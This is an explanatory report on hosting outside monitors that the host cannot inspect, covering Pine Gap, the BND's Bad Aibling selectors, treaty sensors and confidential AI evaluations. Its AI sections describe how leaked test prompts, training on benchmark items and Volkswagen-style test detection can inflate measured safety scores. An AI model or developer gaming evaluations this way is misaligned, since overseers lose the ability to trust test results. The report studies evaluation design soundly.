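# Hosting outside evaluators and monitoring systems that the host cannot inspect

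## Why an outside monitor is hidden from its host, and what the host risks

States and companies sometimes let an outside party monitor or test something of theirs, and agree not to examine everything the outsider does. The United States gathers intelligence from a station in the Australian desert. Arms-control inspectors leave sealed sensors in another country's nuclear plants. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) let outside assessors test their models with questions the companies' staff have never read. The outsider usually has a reason for the secrecy, and the host takes on risks it cannot fully check.

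The *host* is the party that admits the outsider or owns the thing being examined. The *operator* is the outside party that runs the monitoring equipment or the tests. An AI company is a host even when the assessor works off-site, because the company owns the model. The term "host" comes from nuclear arms control, where engineers pair the host with a "monitor". *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, treats host and monitor as "two mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful) parties" who must both trust the same data system.

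### What a host may be unable to inspect

Four things may lie out of a host's sight: the equipment, the tasking, the data sent out, and the conduct of the operator's staff.

The *equipment* is the physical device and the software on it. A host might have a locked cabinet in its own building that it has no right to open, and might learn little from opening it. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) points out that an inspector can check a simple device by eye or by X-ray, but cannot check a programmable chip that way. Treaty engineers use *certification* for the host's check that the device is safe to have in its facility and will reveal nothing outside the agreement. *Authentication* is the operator's check that the data are correct and that nobody has altered the device to fake compliance. Both sides want to confirm that the device does what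 they agreed and nothing more. Ruling out anything more is difficult, and Brotz accepts that comparing a device's functions with an agreed list will leave some doubt.

*Tasking* is the set of instructions that specify what a monitoring system looks for. In communications interception, these are often *selectors*, which are search terms such as a telephone number or an e-mail address. In an AI test, they are the *prompts*, or questions, that the evaluator gives the model. A host could know every part of an antenna without knowing whose calls the operator uses it to intercept.

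The *data sent out* of the host's territory may be encrypted. Even data that the host can read may contain a hidden message, since a device can put one inside an ordinary-looking digital signature (a *subliminal channel*).

*Staff conduct* covers what the operator's people do on site: where they go, what they write down, whom they talk to afterwards.

A host can see all of the equipment and none of the tasking, or the reverse, but the four are harder to separate than they look. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that an AI company may not need to read an evaluator's questions but does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds. If the company watches the evaluator's work to get that assurance, it sees the questions anyway. The paper defines this difficulty using sets. Let $P_M$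 be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what it needs from the evaluator, and let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be the same for the evaluator. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, so that each side needs something the other wants to withhold.

### Why operators keep things from their hosts

An intelligence agency protects its *sources and methods*, the people and techniques that supply its information, because a target who learns of them can change telephones or feed the agency false material. Even a friendly host is a risk. Its officials may talk, a third country may have spies among them, and the host may disagree about whether a particular target is legitimate. AI evaluators have a milder version of the same worry, because a set of questions about cyberattacks can itself contain harmful information, as Bucknall and colleagues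 note.

Tampering is the bigger concern when the host is also the party under inspection. According to the 1988 Sandia paper, a cheating host could forge a sensor's output, modify it, or resend old readings. The paper describes a design in which every party can read all the data but none can forge it undetected. The risk of tampering therefore justifies hiding less from the host than one might expect, at least where the parties can build the system together.

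Secrecy also helps keep tests valid, and it is harder to do without for this purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain Volkswagen cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and weakened the emission controls when the car was not being tested. Volkswagen could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

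### What happens when test prompts leak

Suppose an operator holds 500 secret prompts meant to draw dangerous answers from a model, and the model fails on 50 of them, or 10%. The developer then sees a random half of the prompts, including about 25 of the failures, and trains the model to handle those 25 but changes nothing else. When the operator repeats the test, the model passes all the leaked prompts and still fails about 25 of the others, so the measured failure rate falls to about 5%. The model still fails close to 10% of the time on new prompts that the operator writes.

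If the true failure rate is $f$ and the developer has seen and patched a share $s$ of the prompts, the measured rate will be $f(1-s)$. For example, if the true rate is 10% and half of 500 prompts have leaked and been patched, the measured rate falls to 5%. The standard error at a 10% rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so the fall looks too large to be chance, and an operator who does not know of the leak has little reason to doubt the improvement. If the operator knows which half leaked, comparing the halves makes the problem obvious, because the leaked half has no failures in 250 prompts and the other half has 25.

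The calculation assumes that the repairs do not carry over to other prompts. If the developer used the 25 failures to find and fix the weakness behind them, the rate on fresh prompts would fall as well, and showing the developer the prompts would have done some good. Staff at the AI company Anthropic made a related complaint in 2023, after the evaluation group now called METR had audited one of its models. They said they could have helped METR find concerning behaviour if they had known more about the audit's design. Bucknall and colleagues take the point seriously. They answer that a company can help by giving evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, and that independence is worth some wasted effort.

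In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers trained models to spot security flaws in code and deliberately mixed parts of the test set into the training data. Scores rose almost linearly with the share leaked, as the formula predicts. Leaking a fifth of the test set added 0.08 to 0.11 to the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers let four publicly available models keep writing after answering a test question, then checked whether they reproduced other questions from the same test, word for word and with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one well-known set of coding problems. Its average score across 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of the four, but it fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the reproduced items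 were marked wrong. That adjustment is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those items unaided. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points each, so contamination on this scale is avoidable. The paper also reports that another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stated grading rules absent from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, though an automatic judge did the counting and each model had only one attempt per task. These results show how much test material in the training data can raise a score, but they don't prove that a developer has misused prompts an outside evaluator sent it in confidence.

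Some evaluators accept partial exposure in order to be useful. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language for its AILuminate safety test and keeps another 12,000 private for the official run. It also offers developers an online practice test, which uses a random subset of roughly half the full prompt set, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. A developer that logged the prompts its system received during practice would be close to the position in the example.

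### What the host risks

Espionage is the most obvious risk, because an operator with access can look at more than it came for. In a paper for the 2010 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK government expected inspectors of warhead dismantlement to request access to highly sensitive sites and weapon components, which the host would have to manage carefully. AI companies worry most about their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious ways for secrets to leak. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out parts of the model's internal design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between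 them.

Access that lets an outside operator inspect a system may also let it interfere with that system. Charnock and colleagues list tampering with the model as a danger of deep access. In Brotz's account, the host's safety staff and security staff both help certify a foreign device. Sabotage is worse than espionage in one respect, because a host that cannot inspect the equipment may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

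A host may also become complicit in acts it never approved. Australia's stated policy is that foreign forces operate at facilities on its soil with its "full knowledge and concurrence". The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* explains that concurrence means approving a capability's presence in Australia, not every activity or tasking. The present defence minister, Richard Marles, concedes much the same, according to Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a 'Joint' Pine Gap* (2026), an article hostile to the policy. After American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites, campaigners against nuclear weapons argued that any contribution from the Pine Gap station could make Australia both complicit and a target, as *Involvement in US strikes on Iran could make Australia a target* recounts. Their argument depends on whether Pine Gap contributed,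 which the public cannot check.

The same gap exposes the host to legal liability. A company that lets an evaluator take away training data may be handing over its users' personal information, and Bucknall and colleagues mention the European Union's data protection law as an obstacle to such transfers. A government that has vouched for the activities it hosts has a different problem, because it will find it hard to plead ignorance later. A 2016 brief from the Australian Department of Defence contains a prepared answer to the question of whether activities at Pine Gap break domestic or international law. The answer is that everything there is lawful and takes place with the government's full knowledge and concurrence.

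Finally, the host can lose public trust even when the operator has behaved perfectly, because it has no way to show that it did.

### Why a contract may not be enough

To protect itself, the host can write the limits into an agreement and attach a penalty for breaking them. Suppose the operator would gain $G$ by breaking the agreement and would pay a penalty $F$ if the host found out, which happens with probability $p$. The penalty deters the operator only if $pF > G$. If the host would notice one breach in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain. The secrecy that the host agreed to keeps $p$ low. Between states, there may also be no court to collect the penalty.

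Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic and think evaluators are unlikely to leak. They would combine non-disclosure agreements with accounts that expire automatically, escorts on site, and logs of who opened which file. These measures are sensible, and other industries use them. But the logs work by raising $p$, and a log detailed enough to reveal misconduct may also reveal the test. Ordinary record-keeping therefore does not give the host that assurance while preserving the operator's secrecy.

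The operator has the same problem in reverse. AI companies offer some customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what the customer sends, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, add that prompts can end up in training data by accident, which penalties cannot deter. They propose running the test inside a secure enclave instead, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Many of them work for Google, which supplied both the model and the cloud service for their trial.

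### Secrecy towards the host and secrecy towards the public

A host may know much that its own parliament or customers do not. Australian ministers have claimed full knowledge of Pine Gap for decades, yet in 1999 the parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties was still asking for a classified briefing, a copy of the secret agreement behind the station, and a visit. A campaign page, *NMD/Pine Gap/Star Wars*, quotes the committee's complaint that it was "entrusted with less information than can be found in a public library". A defence minister said in a *Ministerial Statement* (2019) that relatively few people could be briefed on the most sensitive work.

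FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, reversed the usual arrangement in which a test is hidden from the company being tested. The research group Epoch AI wrote it, and the AI company OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. According to a comment from Epoch in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. The discussion contains no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But giving the tested company access to nearly everything while telling the public very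 little protects neither the test nor confidence in it.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions and answer keys private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, has long worked this way. The proposal suits tests better than intelligence stations, whose purpose can be as sensitive as their targets.

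### The ten cases

The last column gives the main things that the host could not inspect, or could inspect only in part.

| Case | Host | Operator | Out of the host's sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Gap | Australia | United States | Equipment and tasking, each in part |
| Bad Aibling | Germany's foreign intelligence service | US National Security Agency | Tasking: whom many of the selectors belonged to |
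| Inspectors in Iraq, nuclear cameras in Iran | Iraq; Iran | United Nations inspectors; International Atomic Energy Agency | Iraq: equipment, data sent out, staff conduct. Iran: equipment |
| Sealed treaty sensors | The inspected state | The inspecting state | Equipment once sealed; any message concealed in the data sent out |
| Interception in telephone networks | Telephone companies | Police and intelligence agencies | Equipment, tasking, data sent out |
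| Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain | Huawei | The centre's staff, under British government oversight | Test methods and staff conduct, in part |
| Monitoring devices in AI chips | The chips' owner | A chip maker or a government | Equipment, data sent out |
| AI tests in sealed hardware | Google DeepMind | Outside evaluators, among them Singapore's AI safety institute | Test questions |
| AI tests on the evaluator's own systems | AI companies | Government institutes and private evaluators | Equipment, test questions, staff conduct |
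| Evaluators inside AI companies | AI companies | Outside evaluation groups | Staff conduct, in part |

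## Pine Gap, an American intelligence station in Australia

Pine Gap is a satellite ground station about 20 kilometres from Alice Springs, in central Australia. The United States built it and owns the satellites it controls, and the two countries run the station together. Australia is a close ally and has had almost sixty years to press for more access, so Pine Gap is a good test of how much access a friendly host can get.

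The founding agreement of 9 December 1966 provided for a "joint defence space research facility", kept the land in Australian ownership, and gave the United States all the access it needed. The public heard only about a space base, as ABC's *Expanse podcast series explores Pine Gap and America's Spies in the Outback* (2024) recounts. Nobody consulted the Arrernte people, on whose country the station stands.

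A second agreement, still classified, contains most of what a host would want to know. It covers how the two countries choose what the satellites listen to, who may read the results, and who may enter which part of the building. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar who had studied the station since the late 1960s, described the agreement at a hearing of the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties (*Official Committee Hansard*, 1999). He had never seen the document but had talked to most of the people who drafted it.

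### What the station does

Pine Gap's main work is signals intelligence, the interception of other people's electronic signals. Its satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and stay over the same region. They pick up signals from the ground and send them down to Pine Gap, where staff process and analyse them.

Ball told the hearing that the satellites collected four kinds of signal. The original target was telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends to its designers during a test flight. Soviet telemetry helped the United States check compliance with arms-control agreements. The satellites also picked up radar emissions, transmissions sent up to communications satellites, and microwave links on the ground, which carried long-distance telephone calls. As newer satellites took over monitoring the Soviet Union, the Americans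 turned the older ones towards China, Vietnam, the Middle East and South Asia.

The station has since taken on more work. According to *The militarisation of Pine Gap*, it has relayed data from American missile-warning satellites since late 1999 and appears to have begun intercepting traffic from foreign communications satellites in the early 2000s. Richard Tanter, another scholar of the station, writes in Scoop's *Target Finding for the Empire* that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed that Pine Gap helps to locate mobile phones. The station had two antennas at first, about 18 by 1999 and 45 by 2026.

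*The SIGINT Satellites of Pine Gap* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2015) concludes that the station's role has grown far beyond what the Australian government understood when it accepted the base. A host that approves a monitoring system once may be hosting a very different system decades later.

### How Australian access grew

According to Ball, the operations building had three sections. One kept the satellites in position and pointed at their targets, another ran the computers that processed the signals, and the Signals Analysis Section extracted the intelligence. Australians could not enter the analysis section until 1980, so they could work at the station without seeing the intercepted conversations that arrived in that section.

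Since then Australians have had access to everything except the American cryptographic room, where US staff encode their own messages. Australia has its own room and can keep Americans out of it. People who worked there told Ball that each side wandered into the other's room anyway. This small exception presumably leaves the Americans a way to send messages home that Australia has no right to monitor.

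Australians also gained a part in choosing what the satellites listened to. The Joint Reconnaissance Schedule Committee met every morning to set the targets for the next 24 hours, within a monthly plan that followed instructions from Canberra and Washington. An Australian chaired the committee from 1980. The classified agreement included criteria for resolving conflicts, for example if Australia wanted to listen to Indonesia on a day when the Americans wanted Iraq. Those criteria have not been published, so it is hard to know how much the chair can achieve.

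By 2016 Ball was satisfied about Australian access. *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016) describes Australians as "completely enmeshed" in the station's management. They served as deputy chief of the facility, deputy chief of operations and chief of intelligence operations, and every team of interest had an Australian member. But the paper adds that the United States assigns the vast majority of the satellites' tasks, according to American priorities. The chief of the facility has always been an American.

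Half the staff at Pine Gap are Australian, as ministers often point out, but many of them do not work in intelligence. Of about 420 Australians there in June 2008, Ball and his co-authors count roughly 50 in operations, 50 police guards and 320 employees of contractors, many of whom cook, clean or look after the gardens. Declassified Australia puts the number of people of both nationalities in intelligence work at about 180, so the 50 Australians in operations would be 28% of the total. These estimates are about a decade old or more, and the Department of Defence has not released newer ones. Fifty Australians spread through the operations teams could still tell Canberra a great deal about what the station does, though they could not run it without the Americans.

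### What "full knowledge and concurrence" covers

Bob Hawke's Labor government introduced the phrase "full knowledge and concurrence" in 1988, after years of public worry that the American bases had reduced Australia's sovereignty. Christopher Pyne, then defence minister, gave the fullest official definition in his 2019 *Ministerial Statement*. *Full knowledge* means that Australia has "a full and detailed understanding of any capability or activity" on its territory. *Concurrence* means that Australia agrees to the purpose of a capability, but not that it approves each use.

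Pyne also said that the policy requires the Americans to consult Australia about any new purpose, or a significant change to an old one, and to brief Australia on the results. They must also give notice of new equipment, including communications links, early enough for Australia to check that it fits the agreed purposes. Australia can withdraw its agreement if it thinks this necessary.

Suppose a satellite locates a mobile phone in a foreign city, and American forces then bomb the building where the phone is. Under the policy, Australia has a say in whether Pine Gap should be able to locate phones at all, and Australians at the station may have had some influence over the choice to listen to that city that day. But the Americans decided who would receive the location and whether to strike, and nothing in Pyne's definition gives Australia a vote on either. The promised briefing on results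 might come after the bombing, so an Australian minister could sincerely claim full knowledge of the station without having heard of the strike.

The government says this is enough. Pyne told Parliament that Australia had full oversight, that Australians were directly involved in operations and tasking, and that everything at the station complied with Australian and international law. Paul Dibb, who oversaw Pine Gap as a senior defence official from 1988 to 1991, told the 1999 hearing that Australia had known the station thoroughly since the late 1980s.

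Critics answer that knowing about a system is different from controlling it. Peter Cronau, writing for Declassified Australia in July 2026, argues that Australia has few details and little control, because it does not command the satellites, the collection software or the networks that distribute the intelligence. He also cites a leaked NSA document that refers to Australia's "Full Knowledge and Compliance", and treats "compliance" as if it meant that Australia obeys orders. That one word seems to be weak evidence, because the same sentence rules out operating Pine Gap for any purpose without the Australian government's knowledge and compliance. This sounds more like a garbled version of the official policy.

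Critics have a better example from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Tanter says the United States gave Israel intelligence from Pine Gap on Egyptian positions in the Sinai without Australia's concurrence (Doherty, 2025, *A remote spy base and a ‘criminal’ blockade raise questions*). Cronau adds that the Americans put the station on nuclear alert during the same war without telling the prime minister, Gough Whitlam. Both events came before Australians entered the analysis section and before the policy had its name. They show why Australia needed better access, but not whether the later arrangements would have prevented a repeat.

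Both sides accept that Australians work throughout the station and that Washington sets most of its tasks. They disagree about whether a host can call itself sovereign when it has no veto over individual operations. Ball and his co-authors also point out that, because its access has improved, Australia now shares responsibility for the consequences of the station's operations.

### The relay station that runs itself

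The policy worked best where Australians sat beside Americans and did the same job. But in the 1990s the United States asked to build the Relay Ground Station at Pine Gap, a facility that needed hardly any staff. It passes on the missile-warning data and replaced a larger base at Nurrungar in South Australia, where almost 500 people had worked at its peak.

*Hiding from the Light* (Tanter, 2019) examines the papers that went to a committee of senior ministers in 1997. The new station would run automatically, under remote control from the United States, and relay data to an air force base near Denver without processing it in Australia. Being at the station would therefore not show an Australian how the Americans used the data. The defence minister conceded in a submission that full knowledge and concurrence "would require different arrangements".

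It made five proposals. The two governments would agree on the system's missions and review them every year. Australia would receive the data and the resulting reports in real time. Australia would also help decide the satellites' tasks. Australians would join the team that monitored the relay equipment, and others would work in the control centre in the United States.

Tanter thinks each of these falls short. Receiving a copy of the data does not let Australia stop anyone else from using it, and the team at Pine Gap mostly checks that the machinery works. Australia has usually posted about three corporals or sergeants and a flight lieutenant to the American control centre, all too junior to raise a serious objection. His larger complaint is that the published papers discuss early warning but not the satellites' other use, showing American planners which enemy missile silos have already fired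 and which are still worth attacking. Tanter is a former president of an anti-nuclear campaign's Australian board. He acknowledges that he cannot be certain what ministers read, because the censors removed more than a third of the submission.

Australia's right to the satellite data allowed its air force to begin operating its own system for turning the data into intelligence in 2015. Australia could have learned very little from the equipment on its soil.

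### The parliamentary inquiry of 1999

Only a few ministers and officials hold most of this "full knowledge". Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties discovered this when the government asked it to review a ten-year extension of the Pine Gap agreement. The committee's report, *An Agreement to extend the period of operation* (1999), describes its attempt to fulfil its duty to advise whether the extension was in the national interest.

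In July 1998 the committee asked to visit the station and hear a private briefing there. The defence minister refused, saying access was limited to people with a "need to know", and offered a comprehensive briefing in Canberra instead. The committee asked again in December and promised confidentiality, but a new minister gave the same answer. The briefings took place in March 1999 and contained no classified information, because a senior defence official had decided to limit what the committee heard.

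The members were especially annoyed to learn that American legislators were treated better, as a committee of the US House of Representatives had visited Pine Gap twice in 1997. The Australian government explained that members of Congress directly oversee the American defence department, while in Australia only the relevant ministers, the leader of the opposition and two opposition spokesmen receive full briefings.

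The committee then heard from Ball and Dibb, and learned more from them in one morning of public testimony than it had from the department. Ball supported the station because he believed no other source could supply the same intelligence. He did not think a visit would help much, because members would get "donuts and coffee", see some antennas and a large computer room, and still have to decide for themselves whether to support what went on there. He thought the government should explain the station's functions and keep only technical methods and particular targets secret. Senator Barney Cooney replied that Parliament, as the elected body, should be able to look at anything so important.

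Both could be right. A tour is weak evidence of what the station is tasked to do, and the committee would have learned much more from a classified briefing or the text of the classified agreement.

In its report, the committee asked for all three and recommended a protocol for reviewing security treaties, with confidential briefings as detailed as those Parliament's other security committees received. The majority supported the extension in principle and found "no reason to object" on the limited evidence it had. Four Labor members dissented, wanting the government to delay the extension until the committee had its information or Parliament had a national security committee with access to the station. They too expected they would have approved the extension if the department had been more open.

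### The risk of nuclear attack

Australian leaders have admitted for decades that hosting the station makes the country a more likely target. Hawke accepted in 1984 that the joint facilities brought some added risk of nuclear attack. His foreign minister, Bill Hayden, said two years later that the facilities would probably be high-priority targets in an all-out nuclear exchange. Dibb has since said that Pine Gap would be "by far China's most important and time-urgent nuclear target".

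Ministers who accepted this risk thought the station made nuclear war less likely. If the United States can detect a missile launch at once, an enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack, and the Americans are less likely to retaliate against a false alarm. Australia also relies on America's promise of nuclear protection, and Hawke and Pyne both argued that it should contribute something in return. The argument is reasonable, but the people of Alice Springs bear far more of the risk than other Australians.

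Secrecy does not reduce this danger. Ball told the committee that the Soviet Union could see the size of the station in its own satellite photographs and knew that heads of the CIA visited regularly. He thought the secrecy was meant to protect the station's methods.

### Strikes abroad

According to the Lowy Institute, former prime minister Malcolm Fraser argued that Pine Gap had become integral to America's drone war, but others challenged this claim. The war in Gaza renewed the debate. In November 2023, a former employee told Declassified Australia that the station was monitoring Gaza and gathering intelligence useful to Israel. Tanter considers it "highly probable" that Israel has received Pine Gap data since October 2023. He bases this on the satellites' coverage, the 1973 precedent, and leaked agreements under which the NSA shares intelligence with Israel. This evidence makes it plausible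 that the intelligence reached Israel, but it does not connect Pine Gap to any particular strike.

In October 2025 a Senate committee asked the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, whether Pine Gap had assisted Israeli strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. She replied that the government does not comment on the station's operations. The American attack on Iran in 2026 raised similar questions, and the government said Australia was "not involved". *Australia's Deepening Involvement in US War on Iran* (Cronau, 2026) calls this a deception, since modern air strikes depend on intelligence as well as bombers. *The spy base we're not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that by October defence experts were saying Pine Gap intelligence was probably supporting the strikes, and that the government was still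 refusing to answer.

The Australian government's refusal to comment on Pine Gap's role in strikes protects operations, but it also prevents the government from clearing itself of false accusations. If ministers denied involvement whenever Pine Gap had nothing to do with a strike, their silence about any other strike would confirm that it was involved.

### Protests and the courts

The government has sometimes prosecuted protesters under laws with heavy penalties. In 2017, six peace activists who had walked onto the station's land stood trial under the Defence (Special Undertakings) Act and faced up to seven years in prison (The Echo, 2017). More recent cases have involved lesser charges.

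On 27 November 2023, Carmen Escobar Robinson and Tommy Walker locked their arms into a barrel of concrete on the only main road to Pine Gap. A police inspector estimated that the protest disrupted more than a hundred workers. At their trial in September 2025 they argued that the law allowed them to use force to prevent a crime, and that the crime was genocide in Gaza. Their lawyer called Tanter to explain the station's part in it.

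The prosecutor objected to Tanter's evidence, according to Declassified Australia's *PROTEST AND POWER ON THE ROAD TO PINE GAP* (2025). She said that "a blind person can see" a "systematic annihilation" of the Palestinian people, but that this was not the issue before the court. She argued that Tanter had never worked at the base and had no actual knowledge of how anyone used its intelligence. People who did have that knowledge could face up to 25 years in prison for discussing it. If courts accepted her argument, nobody could testify about Pine Gap, because anyone who knew enough would not be free to speak.

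The judge heard Tanter but excluded his evidence as irrelevant, so the trial made no finding about what the station had done. He ruled that the defence required an application of force, and that sitting in the road was not one. He found both defendants guilty of failing to cease loitering, recorded no conviction, and imposed six-month good behaviour bonds and a levy of $150 each. Two more people blocked the road for nine hours on 9 October 2025 and faced the same charge. The New Daily reported a year later that an Alice Springs court had recently received evidence alleging that Pine Gap assisted Israeli operations in Gaza. In July 2026 hundreds of protesters drove in convoy at Alice Springs to demand the station's closure and the return of the land to its Arrernte custodians, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Pine Gap protest exposes Australia’s Indigenous rights hypocrisy* (2026).

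### A Chinese station in Argentina

Argentina accepted much less access when it agreed to host a Chinese deep-space station in the province of Neuquén. A Chinese military agency operates the station, which has a 35-metre antenna for communicating with spacecraft, including China's missions to the Moon. Under the agreement, which Argentina's Congress approved in 2015, China received the use of about 200 hectares for fifty years, with tax exemptions, and Argentina agreed not to interfere with the station's normal activities. A later protocol limits the station to civilian use.

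In return, Argentina's space agency is entitled to 10% of the antenna's time, an average of 2.4 hours a day. This is valuable to Argentine scientists but does little for oversight. They know what the antenna does while they are using it, but the agreement doesn't give them a place in the control room for the rest of the day, which the Australians do have at Pine Gap.

In April 2024, after the American ambassador publicly questioned the arrangement, President Javier Milei's government sent officials to inspect the station. The foreign minister, Diana Mondino, said afterwards that they had not identified any military personnel. Inspectors on such a visit can see who is on site and what equipment is visible that day, but not where the antenna pointed last month or what it received. An antenna that can follow a lunar probe could also have military uses, and to rule those out the inspectors would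 have needed complete operating records and some way to check them. Argentina did not end the agreement after the inspection, and the station was still operating in 2025.

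## American search terms at the German station of Bad Aibling

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), intercepts satellite communications at its station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. For years it also searched this traffic for the American NSA, using search terms, called selectors, that the NSA supplied. Here the host ran the equipment, whereas at Pine Gap the operator owns the satellites and the host's staff work alongside it. Although the BND could read every selector, it used more than 2,000 that it later decided it should have refused.

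Most of what the public knows about the American selectors, or search terms, at Bad Aibling comes from Graulich's 2015 report to the Bundestag, the German parliament. Kurt Graulich is a former federal judge whom the government hired to examine the selectors that the BND had rejected. By his account, the Americans had their own base at Bad Aibling from 1952 until 2004, when the BND took over the antennas. Under an agreement signed in 2002, the two services then ran a joint unit with a German head. The Americans mostly had separate offices and never had access to the BND's internal networks. Most of the Americans left in May 2012, but the BND kept using their selectors to search.

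### How a selector got into the system

The BND regularly collected new selectors from the NSA and ran them through a filter program called DAFIS, which had three stages:

1. It removed selectors with an obvious German marker, such as the telephone code +49 or an internet address ending in .de.
2. It compared the rest with a list of numbers and addresses that belong to Germans but do not look German, such as the foreign telephone line of a German company.
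3. It looked for conflicts with "German interests". Nobody had defined this term. BND staff had worked it out from experience, and by 2015 it covered the member states of the European Union and NATO.

Selectors that passed went into the interception system. When a message matched one, DAFIS also checked the message, including its content, and discarded it if the person at the other end was protected. The remaining messages went automatically to the NSA, with a copy to the BND's analysts.

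Suppose a German engineer working in Nairobi uses a Kenyan mobile phone, and the NSA supplies the number. The first stage finds no German country code. The second stops the number only if the BND knows whose it is, and staff added numbers they happened to learn of rather than looking for those of Germans abroad. The third helps only if something about the number matches an interest that somebody has thought to enter. If all three miss, the NSA receives the engineer's intercepted calls unless their content reveals that he is German.

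### Why the BND could read a selector and not know its purpose

A telephone number shows which country it belongs to, but not why an intelligence service wants it. The NSA's telephone selectors came with comments from its analysts. Some comments were explanations, and others were only codes, such as CT for counter-terrorism. In July 2007 a BND employee asked the NSA what one comment meant, and an NSA employee sent him a list of general abbreviations as a preliminary answer. Only the NSA could see the comments on internet selectors.

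The BND did not know how many people the selectors represented. Computers write the same e-mail address in different ways (the @ sign can appear as "%40", for instance), and a search system needs a selector for each version, so one address can require about 20. A million such selectors might represent 50,000 addresses or several times that number. The BND could not calculate the number because it did not know how the NSA generated the versions.

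Whether a selector is legitimate can depend on its purpose. Some of the rejected selectors belonged to companies, and Graulich points out that a firm's work on tunnels or hardened buildings can serve civilian or military ends. If the NSA suspected such a firm of helping to build a bunker for a weapons programme, listening to it would be ordinary intelligence work. If the NSA wanted to help an American competitor win a contract, monitoring the same telephone number would be economic espionage. Graulich declined to call these selectors economic espionage because he had no evidence of the NSA's intentions. He had tried to contact the agency and failed, so economic espionage was neither proven nor ruled out.

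### What the BND rejected, and how late

In February 2015 a parliamentary committee investigating the NSA asked for evidence that the agency had used Bad Aibling against German targets or interests. The BND then compiled a list of the 39,082 selectors it had rejected since 2005, of which 36,164 were for internet traffic and 2,918 for telephones. DAFIS had stopped most of them before use, but others had been active for a time.

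Graulich says that the rejected selectors were at most a few in every thousand that the NSA supplied. If the share was three in a thousand, the NSA supplied about 13 million selectors, too many for any team to read one by one. Until June 2008, BND staff searched the selectors by hand for German telephone codes and company names, and compared them with the list of known Germans. DAFIS replaced these manual checks only then, about four years after the joint unit began.

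An early warning came at the end of 2005, when staff noticed that the NSA had submitted 74 foreign telephone numbers belonging to the European aerospace group EADS and its helicopter maker, Eurocopter. Staff could identify the numbers from the NSA's own comments. The BND removed them in January 2006, but it later overwrote part of its record of rejections when it reinstalled a database. About half of the 74 appear on the 2015 list anyway. The BND says this is probably because the NSA submitted them again and the BND rejected them again. A host that does not keep a record of what it has rejected may have to identify the same selectors again.

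The worst failure came to light in the summer of 2013, when newspapers reported that the NSA had bugged EU offices and a BND manager asked one employee to go through the internet selectors. He picked out e-mail addresses with European endings, and his colleagues marked the domains they considered politically sensitive. The BND then removed slightly more than 2,000 addresses. DAFIS, which had been running for five years, had let them through, apparently because nobody had entered those domains as a German interest. Only an incomplete draft of the employee's list survives.

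DW's *Mass NSA targeting of EU?* (2015) cites a Der Spiegel report that Graulich had found many selectors aimed at entities in two-thirds of EU countries. His open report confirms that selectors for Germans had been active. The 2002 agreement prohibited selectors against Germans. It allowed the joint unit to pursue most European targets only for a limited set of purposes, which excluded systematic surveillance of governments and companies. The BND recalled that the Americans had proposed this European limit themselves. Graulich concluded that the NSA had broken the agreement. He also found that many BND staff did not know its text, and that the two services had held no regular talks about rejected selectors.

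The surveillance probably collected less than one might expect from these numbers. Calls within Europe travel by cable, so a selector for an office in Paris could catch only traffic that reached the office by satellite, typically from countries with poor networks. The likely harm is smaller because of this limit, although the limit doesn't excuse the breach.

Graulich's view of German law is harder to accept. He argued that the system violated nobody's rights in Germany, because it ran automatically there and no human read the messages. He held that the violation occurred in the United States, when NSA staff saw them. But the BND's analysts also received a copy. And if automation removed responsibility, any host could avoid liability by making sure its own staff never looked.

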